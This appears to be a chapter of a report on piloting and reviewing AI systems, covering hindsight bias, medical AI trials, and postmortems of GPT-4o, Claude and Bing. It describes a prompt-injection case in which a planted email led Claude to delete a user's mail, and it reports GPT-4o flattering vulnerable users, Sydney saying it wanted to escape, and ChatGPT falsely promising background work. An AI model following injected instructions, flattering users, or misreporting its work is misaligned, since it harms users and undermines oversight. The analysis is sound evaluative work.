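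Teams should also debrief when work has gone well. Ellis and Davidi (2005) found that soldiers practising navigation on successive days improved more when they reviewed both their successes and failures after each day than when they reviewed only their failures. A team that asks why something went well may discover that it was lucky. CrowdStrike, for example, could have reviewed its successful updates to find out what they had really tested.

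### How knowing the result distorts a review

A failure looks predictable once people know how things ended. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have published more than 800 papers on it. Before President Nixon's visit to China in 1972, researchers asked people how likely various outcomes were, including a meeting with Mao Zedong. Afterwards, people who had thought the meeting unlikely remembered expecting it.

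In experiments published in 1975, people read about unfamiliar events, such as a colonial war in India, and some were told how the events ended. Those readers rated the ending they were given as more likely than other readers did, even when it was false. Being told the ending also changed which facts they thought mattered. Most did not realise that it had influenced them, and they overestimated what they and other people would have known without it.

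Warning people about hindsight bias may not help. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment about a city that had taken no precautions against a flood. The instructions said that the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of flooding was above 10%. Among people who didn't know whether a flood had happened, 76% thought it too unlikely to justify precautions and 24% disagreed. In a second group, who learned that there had been a flood, 57% found the city negligent. Researchers told a third group about the flood and also warned them to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% still found the city negligent.

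Reviewers can also judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly how risky it was. Baron and Hershey (1988) named this outcome bias. In one of their cases, a surgeon performs a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People rated the decision to operate as worse if the patient died than if he lived, although the surgeon had the same information in both versions. Outcome bias also makes bad decisions look better when they happen to turn out well, which is another reason to review near misses.

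An assumptions log should be a better defence against hindsight than a warning, because the team wrote and dated it before anyone knew the result. After the 38 wrong refunds, the refund team could look up what it had believed on 1 June and see that it had already recognised sales as a danger, so nobody could claim that the failure was unforeseeable. A team could also ask an outsider who hasn't heard about the failure which entries in the log look weakest. The experiments on hindsight did not test either idea.

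Hindsight also makes the premortem look more useful than it might have been. The Friday sale seems like an obvious thing for someone on the refund team to have written down only because we know that it happened. In a real session, it might have been one of 18 reasons, and the team might have spent its time on the others.

### How much applies to AI teams

None of these experiments involved a team building or releasing an AI system. The game developers are probably the closest, but they had no comparison group. It would also be expensive to test whether any of the procedures prevents serious failures. If 10% of AI teams had a serious incident each year and premortems reduced this to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after a year. This helps to explain why they count reasons and measure confidence instead.

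The finding on hindsight bias is the most likely to apply to AI pilots, because researchers have observed the bias in many kinds of people and on many subjects, from medical diagnoses to labour disputes. The benefits of debriefs should apply to routine work that a team repeats often, such as checking refunds. A premortem is much less certain to reveal how an AI agent will fail, because the experienced engineers in the torpedo experiment knew how such equipment behaves, while language models often fail in ways that surprise their developers. But a premortem takes only about an hour, so even on this evidence it is worth trying before a pilot, as long as it doesn't replace the pilot.

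An AI team can also collect the evidence that the 1989 experiment lacked. It could save its premortem's list of reasons for failure before launch and, six months later, count how many of its real failures were on the list. If most were missing, the team would know not to rely on its premortems and could look for what the missing failures have in common.

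## Field studies of AI pilots

The most detailed field studies of AI pilots come from medicine, where researchers were used to testing drugs in stages. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar route for AI tools. Developers first test a tool on stored records, then run a silent trial, or shadow mode, on new patients. A small group of clinicians then uses it in patient care, as in phase 1 and 2 drug trials. A large comparative trial, often randomised, comes last.

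### What each stage can detect

Testing a model on stored records shows whether it can recognise a disease, and repeating the test with a second hospital's records shows whether it still can when the patients and equipment are different. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent trial also tests whether the data arrive reliably, whether the tool responds fast enough, and whether it would raise too many alerts to be practical.

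*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. On earlier data it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that, given one infant with a blockage and one without, it would score the first higher 90% of the time. In the silent trial, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the proportion of blockages on each side and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. A live pilot might have exposed the same fault, but only after doctors had started using the scores.

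A silent trial can't show how people will respond to a tool, because clinicians don't see its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes, for example, that such a trial cannot establish whether a tool saves pathologists any time. Vasey and colleagues wrote the DECIDE-AI guideline for early live use, when clinicians do see the output, with the help of 151 experts from 18 countries. Its 27 items cover what researchers should report, including the setting, the users, how they worked with the tool and any safety problems. DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist, so it doesn't specify how well a tool must perform before more clinicians get it.

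Early live use also can't show whether patients are better off without a comparison. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that clinicians who usually agree with a tool may be relying on it sensibly or too much. A randomised trial can measure patient outcomes in either case.

Silent trials vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that qualified. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer compared the model's output with what clinicians found in the same patients, and they reported relatively little about how staff would work with the tool. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. The international CANAIRI project is developing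 some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* mapped the wider research on testing after development instead of pooling the results, because the studies' terms and methods varied so much.

### Two older cases

Google built a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It had matched specialists on stored photographs, with an accuracy above 90%. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as ungradable, often because nurses had taken them in poor light. The protocol required nurses to refer those patients to a specialist, who might be far away, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. At one clinic,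 the internet connection failed for two hours, and the nurses screened 100 patients instead of the usual 200.

Refusing to grade a blurred photograph is a cautious choice in a laboratory, but in these clinics a patient could lose a day's work as a result. The team changed the protocol so that a specialist reviewed rejected images before patients had to travel. Researchers have since tested ARDA, the product based on this system, in live use and in four countries. However, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found no published evidence on ARDA from after it reached the market.

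The second case is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the system from Epic, a supplier of medical records software, before outsiders published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Each hospital could have measured both rates in a silent trial. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

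Many tools still reach patients without going through all these stages. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations which found that fewer than 10% of the AI devices approved by the American regulator had support from prospective trials, which follow new patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) also describes the typical evaluation of language models as retrospective.

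### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision. Its tool AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports how Penda tested the tool.

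Penda's earlier version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice when a clinician pressed a button. Penda staff audited 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess, although by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as 3%. The bigger problem was that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. Penda therefore rebuilt it to run automatically whenever a clinician finished part of the record. A green tick now means no concerns, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red window opens for serious problems and stays until the clinician acknowledges it.

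From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others, it ran in shadow mode. The study covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits.

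In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same proportion as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda's staff went to every clinic to watch people work and found that the advice often arrived too late. The software slowed down as more clinicians used it at once, which nobody had seen in testing. Engineers rewrote it to respond in under three seconds on average. They also adjusted the alerts, some of which had recommended tests that the clinics didn't offer.

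From 1 March, managers and respected colleagues coached the clinicians, and Penda told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it. The table shows how many fewer errors the panel found in visits with the tool than in visits without it.

| Type of error | First month | Main period |
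|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

In the first month, the differences in diagnosis and treatment were small enough to be due to chance. If Penda had stopped the pilot then, it could reasonably have concluded that the tool did little for patients' treatment. The later improvement is less certain than it looks because the margins of error for the two periods overlap. Penda also changed the software, the alerts and the coaching within a few weeks, so the study can't show which changes helped.

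Errors remained common even with the tool. The published figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% without it and 29% with it. But two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The panel also worked from written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement in history-taking may just be better note-taking. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

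The study found no clear benefit to patients' health. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. An infant with low oxygen died in the first month, after the tool had produced several red alerts. The software didn't reliably display alerts then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw any. The other patient, a young adult with chest pain, saw a clinician in the comparison group, who was not shown the tool's red alerts. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable, and found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

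The second death is a strong argument against running a useful tool in shadow mode for long. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent deployment also complicates informed consent. A team could arrange beforehand for someone to see any silent alert about immediate danger. This would make the comparison less clean, but that seems justified.

### The randomised trial that followed

Four days after Penda's study ended, a trial of a nearly identical tool began in Penda's clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a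 missed diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool but only 24 in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial didn't show that the tool helped.

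The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

The tool again improved the records. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts would consider the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* put this finding in its headline, although the trial's main measure was treatment failure.

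Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in 23% of these cases. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so more coaching might have produced a larger effect.

An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. There were 33 serious events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to reveal much about rare harms.

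### GOV.UK Chat and Claude for Chrome

Pilots outside medicine have usually been less formal. The UK's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the government's web pages, and invited 1,000 people to try it in late 2023. The service reported that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but it decided that the answers weren't accurate enough for a government website. The chatbot sometimes made things up, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions, and some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

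In November 2024, the government announced a second trial of the chatbot for up to 15,000 people, up to 15 times as many as in the first, with links from 30 pages of advice for businesses. The first version had fallen short on accuracy. Developers had since added checks on which questions the chatbot should answer, and the government had aimed it at a narrower set of questions. A team can often limit its risks by narrowing the questions, provided that it measures accuracy again before widening the range.

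Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Before the pilot, Anthropic staged 123 such attacks, and 23.6% succeeded. In one, an email said messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

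Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude for Chrome extension, including blocks on certain kinds of site, such as financial services, and requests for confirmation before risky actions such as purchases. The share of staged attacks that succeeded fell to 11.2%. In August 2025, Anthropic released the extension to 1,000 Max plan subscribers, according to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Because some attacks still succeeded, the small number of users was itself an important safeguard.

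Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to its other paying customers in December. With the November expansion, it reported that attacks on its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about 1% of the time, even when the attacker could adapt and try repeatedly, and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk. The test was different from the one in August, so the two figures don't show how much the safeguards had improved. Both figures also come from staged attacks, not from what happened to the 1,000 users in the pilot. Staged attacks were probably the better evidence, because few criminals would have bothered to target so small a group, but outsiders can't tell from them what the pilot itself contributed.

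### Learning from users' reactions

Staged attacks test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for unforeseen problems in ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it. A model picks out past conversations in which the user's mood got worse, checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and groups similar problems together.

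In one conversation, a user asked for a program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote a program that deleted entire rows. Only the user's annoyed reply revealed the mistake. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

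Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour. This helps reviewers decide where to look, but reviewing only those conversations would miss most violations. If the mood got worse in one conversation in ten, for example, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations.

Sheahan checked the method in two ways. It detected known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and newer models were better than older ones at finding problems that human experts had labelled. However, problems were more common in the second test than in real conversations, so a larger share of the model's warnings would be false alarms in ordinary use.

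The method is also likely to miss mistakes that please people. In Penda's 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been happier when they got the medicine they wanted. The customer who was refunded twice wouldn't have complained either. A team that uses this method should therefore also check a random sample of conversations in which the user seemed content.

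### How the studies compare

The table compares the studies on three points that affect how far to trust a decision to expand.

| Study | Control group | Criterion for expansion fixed in advance | Independent authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system in Thailand, 2020 | No | None reported | No, mostly Google staff |
| Epic's sepsis model, 2021 | No, compared scores with patients' records | None, already in wide use | Yes |
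| AI Consult, Korom and colleagues | Yes, randomly chosen clinicians | None reported | No, mainly Penda and OpenAI staff |
| AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues | Yes, randomly chosen clinicians | Main measure fixed, but no rule for expansion reported | Partly |
| GOV.UK Chat, 2023 | No | None in the published findings | No |
| Claude for Chrome, 2025 | No, but staged attacks with and without safeguards | None announced at launch | No |
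| ChatGPT conversations, Sheahan | No, compared conversations that turned sour with others | Not a pilot | No |

The Gates Foundation paid for the later trial of AI Consult, and most of the researchers worked for universities and research institutes. But several worked for Penda, and two of these held stock options in the company. OpenAI had funded the earlier study and helped to analyse its results. It had also given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in the later trial.

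The two studies of AI Consult took place in largely the same clinics within six months. The first found fewer errors in the records, and the second found no clear improvement in patients' health. Both findings can be true because many patients recover even after a mistake. Someone who wanted better records might expand the tool, while someone trying to reduce treatment failures might ask for more evidence.

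A company can avoid picking whichever measure looks best after a pilot by writing down its criteria beforehand. Penda could have decided in January 2025 to give AI Consult to every clinician if treatment errors fell by at least 10% and visits took no more than two minutes longer. The tool would have passed the first test and failed the second, and Penda would have had to decide openly whether the extra time was worth it.

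## Postmortems of AI releases that had passed their tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in a live pilot, but some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI apparently had not set criteria beforehand for weighing such conflicting results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

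### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, its engineers tested many small adjustments to the training separately, then combined them into a single model. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour.

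The April update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review.

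| Stage | What OpenAI looked for | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skill at mathematics, coding and conversation, and a suitable personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers said it felt slightly off, but none explicitly raised flattery |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, and answers about subjects such as suicide | No problem reported |
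| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these stages included a specific test for flattery, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the review. OpenAI did test for deception and invented facts, but mostly to track progress, so a bad result would not directly block a launch.

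The testers' unease was therefore the only warning. OpenAI launched the update because the people in the A/B test had liked it, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted alarming conversations, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected some of them. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another said that after an hour's conversation ChatGPT was insisting they were a divine messenger. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

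The update reached everyone in two days, but OpenAI didn't recognise the fault until the fourth day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account. If the company had paused the rollout at 5% over the weekend, up to 25 million people would still have used the update. That would probably have been enough for the same complaints to appear, and far fewer people would have received bad advice.

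### Why the A/B test missed the flattery

OpenAI assumed, apparently without writing it down, that if people approve of an answer, the answer was good for them. It had used their ratings to train the model, then used ratings and other signs of approval to decide whether to release it. The model could have passed whether it had become more helpful or more flattering. A larger A/B test would only have measured approval more precisely.

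There was already evidence against the assumption. A 2023 Anthropic study, cited by Georgetown Law, found that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written flattery over accurate answers that contradicted the user. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. The assumption does more damage when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication than when they want help with a spreadsheet.

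An entry in an assumptions log could have read, "When users rate an answer highly, it has usually helped them." To test it, experts could have read a random sample of highly rated answers from the old and new versions without knowing which was which. A signpost would have been ratings going up while testers felt uneasy, which is what happened. Simply comparing each rule in OpenAI's published guidance with the list of tests would have shown the team that no test covered flattery.

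In OpenAI's defence, "slightly off" is a vague warning, and readers of the postmortem already know how the release turned out. OpenAI doesn't disclose how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they felt that way about every update, acting on the feeling would have stopped every release. The company could check this by recording each tester's verdict before a launch and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

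OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its review and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the evidence relies on judgement and the A/B test looks good. For some updates, it planned an extra trial stage in which volunteers would give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected few people to notice much difference. By the standard safety specialists apply to hospitals, a compulsory test is a fairly strong action, while a promise to give testers' impressions more weight is weaker because it depends on managers remembering it when the numbers look good.

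### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic has published two postmortems about periods when Claude gave worse answers than usual. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the computers that run Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes software. The table lists all six faults.

| Fault | Period | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
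| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, when Anthropic began installing the repair | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | No figure given |
| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Late August to 4 September 2025 for one model, 12 September for another | No figure given |
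| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | No figure given, but most users of two models kept the default |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | No figure given, only sessions left idle for over an hour |
| A length limit made its programming worse | 16 to 20 April 2026 | No figure given, three models |

In 2025, Anthropic misdirected some requests to servers it had set up for a forthcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company shared work among its servers sent many more requests there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once that happened, their later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

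Misdirecting even a small share of requests can affect many people. If the share had stayed at 0.8% and the misdirected requests had been spread at random, a person who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30% chance of having at least one misdirected.

Claude discarded likely words because engineers mistakenly believed they had solved an old problem. Claude writes by calculating the probability of each possible next word and choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most likely word when it ran on Google's chips, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they thought was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely words, which sometimes returned completely wrong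 results. Claude could answer a question correctly once and fail on the same question the next time.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), safety evaluations, performance measures and spot checks, and had released them to canary groups first. The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also said it had relied too much on tests whose scores varied by chance. Its privacy rules made the faults harder to find by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those users hadn't reported.

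Checking an assumption directly can reveal a fault with far less data than measuring the quality of answers, as a rough calculation for the misdirected requests shows. Suppose the right servers answer 80% of test questions correctly and the wrong ones 60%. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points. Anthropic would need almost a million questions before the fault and another million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If it recorded which kind of server handled each request, it would need only 375 requests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

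Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's change. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different systems, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

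Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. It also planned better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy. It added a check for stray characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

### Claude Code in 2026

In the next episode, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because it sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company explained the change to users in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it alone. The complaints showed that users were unhappy with the new default, which a team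 that looked only at the settings might have missed. Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days.

An ordinary programming error caused the lost reasoning. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, it kept deleting the reasoning at every later step, so Claude kept working without remembering why it had made its earlier choices. Reviews by people and software, several kinds of automatic test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the error. An unrelated experiment on the company's internal servers made it harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

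The length limit was a single instruction telling Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

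InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an earlier outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of studying it first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found.

Anthropic said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as customers. It would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the system prompt. Any change that might make Claude less capable would also get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout.

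### Whether the 2025 remedies could have prevented the 2026 faults

Continuous tests on the live servers would have helped little in 2026, because the servers were working properly. The faults were in Claude Code, the product that sends requests to them. Running the tests through the public version of Claude Code might have revealed the damage from the length limit, but probably not the lost reasoning, unless someone had left a test session idle for more than an hour.

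More sensitive tests were a better remedy for the length limit, since a wider set of tests did reveal the drop. Anthropic had developed such tests after the 2025 faults to identify broken software, but the set it used before releasing the length limit was too narrow. No such test would have prevented the lower reasoning default, because Anthropic already knew about the slight loss of quality and misjudged whether users would accept it. It could have asked a sample of users to try both settings.

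The earlier remedies could plausibly have prevented one of the three later faults. Better tools for investigating complaints might have shortened the other two, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it had finished building them. A more general assumptions log entry, such as "What we test is what customers use", would have been relevant to both episodes. In 2025, some customers' requests were going to servers meant for another version. In 2026, many staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The refund team's entry about running on the model it had tested would also need to cover the instructions, settings and servers around the model.

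### Microsoft's Bing chatbot in India

A Microsoft pilot probably did reveal the problem with the company's Bing chatbot before the launch. In February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of the chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's technology. It soon told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape its confines. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

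But Microsoft had also been testing outside the laboratory. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that the company confirmed it had begun trying out a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user there posted on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude and had said nobody would listen to a complaint about it. Mollman's magazine, *Fortune*, could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled those that Roose and others received later. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that the chatbot told a user who asked how to give feedback that it was perfect and did not learn from feedback.

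Microsoft seems not to have acted on these complaints. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a support worker on the forum who didn't understand the post and asked whether it concerned Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, said after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without anyone reporting such behaviour. He later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked some reports. The forum has since gone offline, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy of the thread.

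It is therefore fairly well established that warnings were on Microsoft's own website more than two months before the launch, but there is no good evidence that the people who decided to launch had read them. Microsoft said insights from India had informed the new version but didn't specify which ones. If anyone acted on the complaints, they didn't do enough, because users met similar behaviour in February. Microsoft then limited the number of exchanges in a chat because it had found that very long chats could confuse the model.

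It is less clear which model the Indian users were complaining about. Microsoft said that Sydney used earlier models. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from a witness, Campbell, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She didn't consider that model a huge risk, but thought OpenAI needed to show that it reliably followed its safety procedures. Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against moving too quickly. Neither account shows that the November complaints concerned GPT-4.

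Parakhin's remark also shows why a lack of complaints is weak evidence. For a complaint to count, a user had to find the right forum, write a clear post and reach someone who understood it. Before a pilot, a team can test its own complaint process by submitting an alarming complaint and checking whether it reaches the person who can stop the rollout.

### What companies leave out, and what happened next

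Companies choose which failures to write about, and they usually choose ones that the public has already noticed. Both of Anthropic's postmortems followed weeks of complaints, and in the first the company said it didn't normally share so much technical detail. Microsoft didn't initially disclose its tests in India. Faults that a canary stopped early rarely appear, as with Google's tally of outages, so the published cases exaggerate how often tests fail and how often users are the first to notice.

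The companies also decide which causes to discuss. Georgetown Law's brief points out that many of OpenAI's safety researchers had left in the year before the GPT-4o update, and that two weeks before the update the *Financial Times* reported large cuts to the time and resources for safety testing. OpenAI's postmortem mentions neither. The brief doesn't show that either contributed to the failure, but a thorough investigation would have considered them. Georgetown Law also asks who approved the update and what test results would have stopped it, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

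Evidence that companies made the changes they promised is scarce. Cloudflare later reported which repairs it had completed, but Anthropic didn't do the same in its 2026 postmortem for the changes it promised in 2025. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user claimed Claude Code still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which are not in the instruction Anthropic said it had withdrawn, so both accounts could be accurate.

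Three months after the GPT-4o update, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had not published technical details of its repairs or arranged an independent check of them. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. This could make OpenAI less selective about which cases it covers, although it still judges what counts as concerning. Its search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, described earlier, would probably miss flattery.

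It is also doubtful whether OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise to take its experts' concerns more seriously. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, though this was a different kind of risk from flattery.

### The four cases compared

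People gave the first warning in all four cases. More sensitive tests might have helped Anthropic, whose users complained only after the faults had reached them. At OpenAI and Microsoft, somebody had noticed a problem before the launch, so those companies also needed a way to delay a launch in response to a warning. The assumptions in the table are inferred from what happened, since none of the companies has published an assumptions log.

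| Case | What the company assumed | What its tests or pilot measured | Who saw the first sign | What it changed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, 2022 | Complaints about serious faults would reach the team | Users' feedback, but Microsoft gave no details | Users in India, before the launch | A limit on the length of chats |
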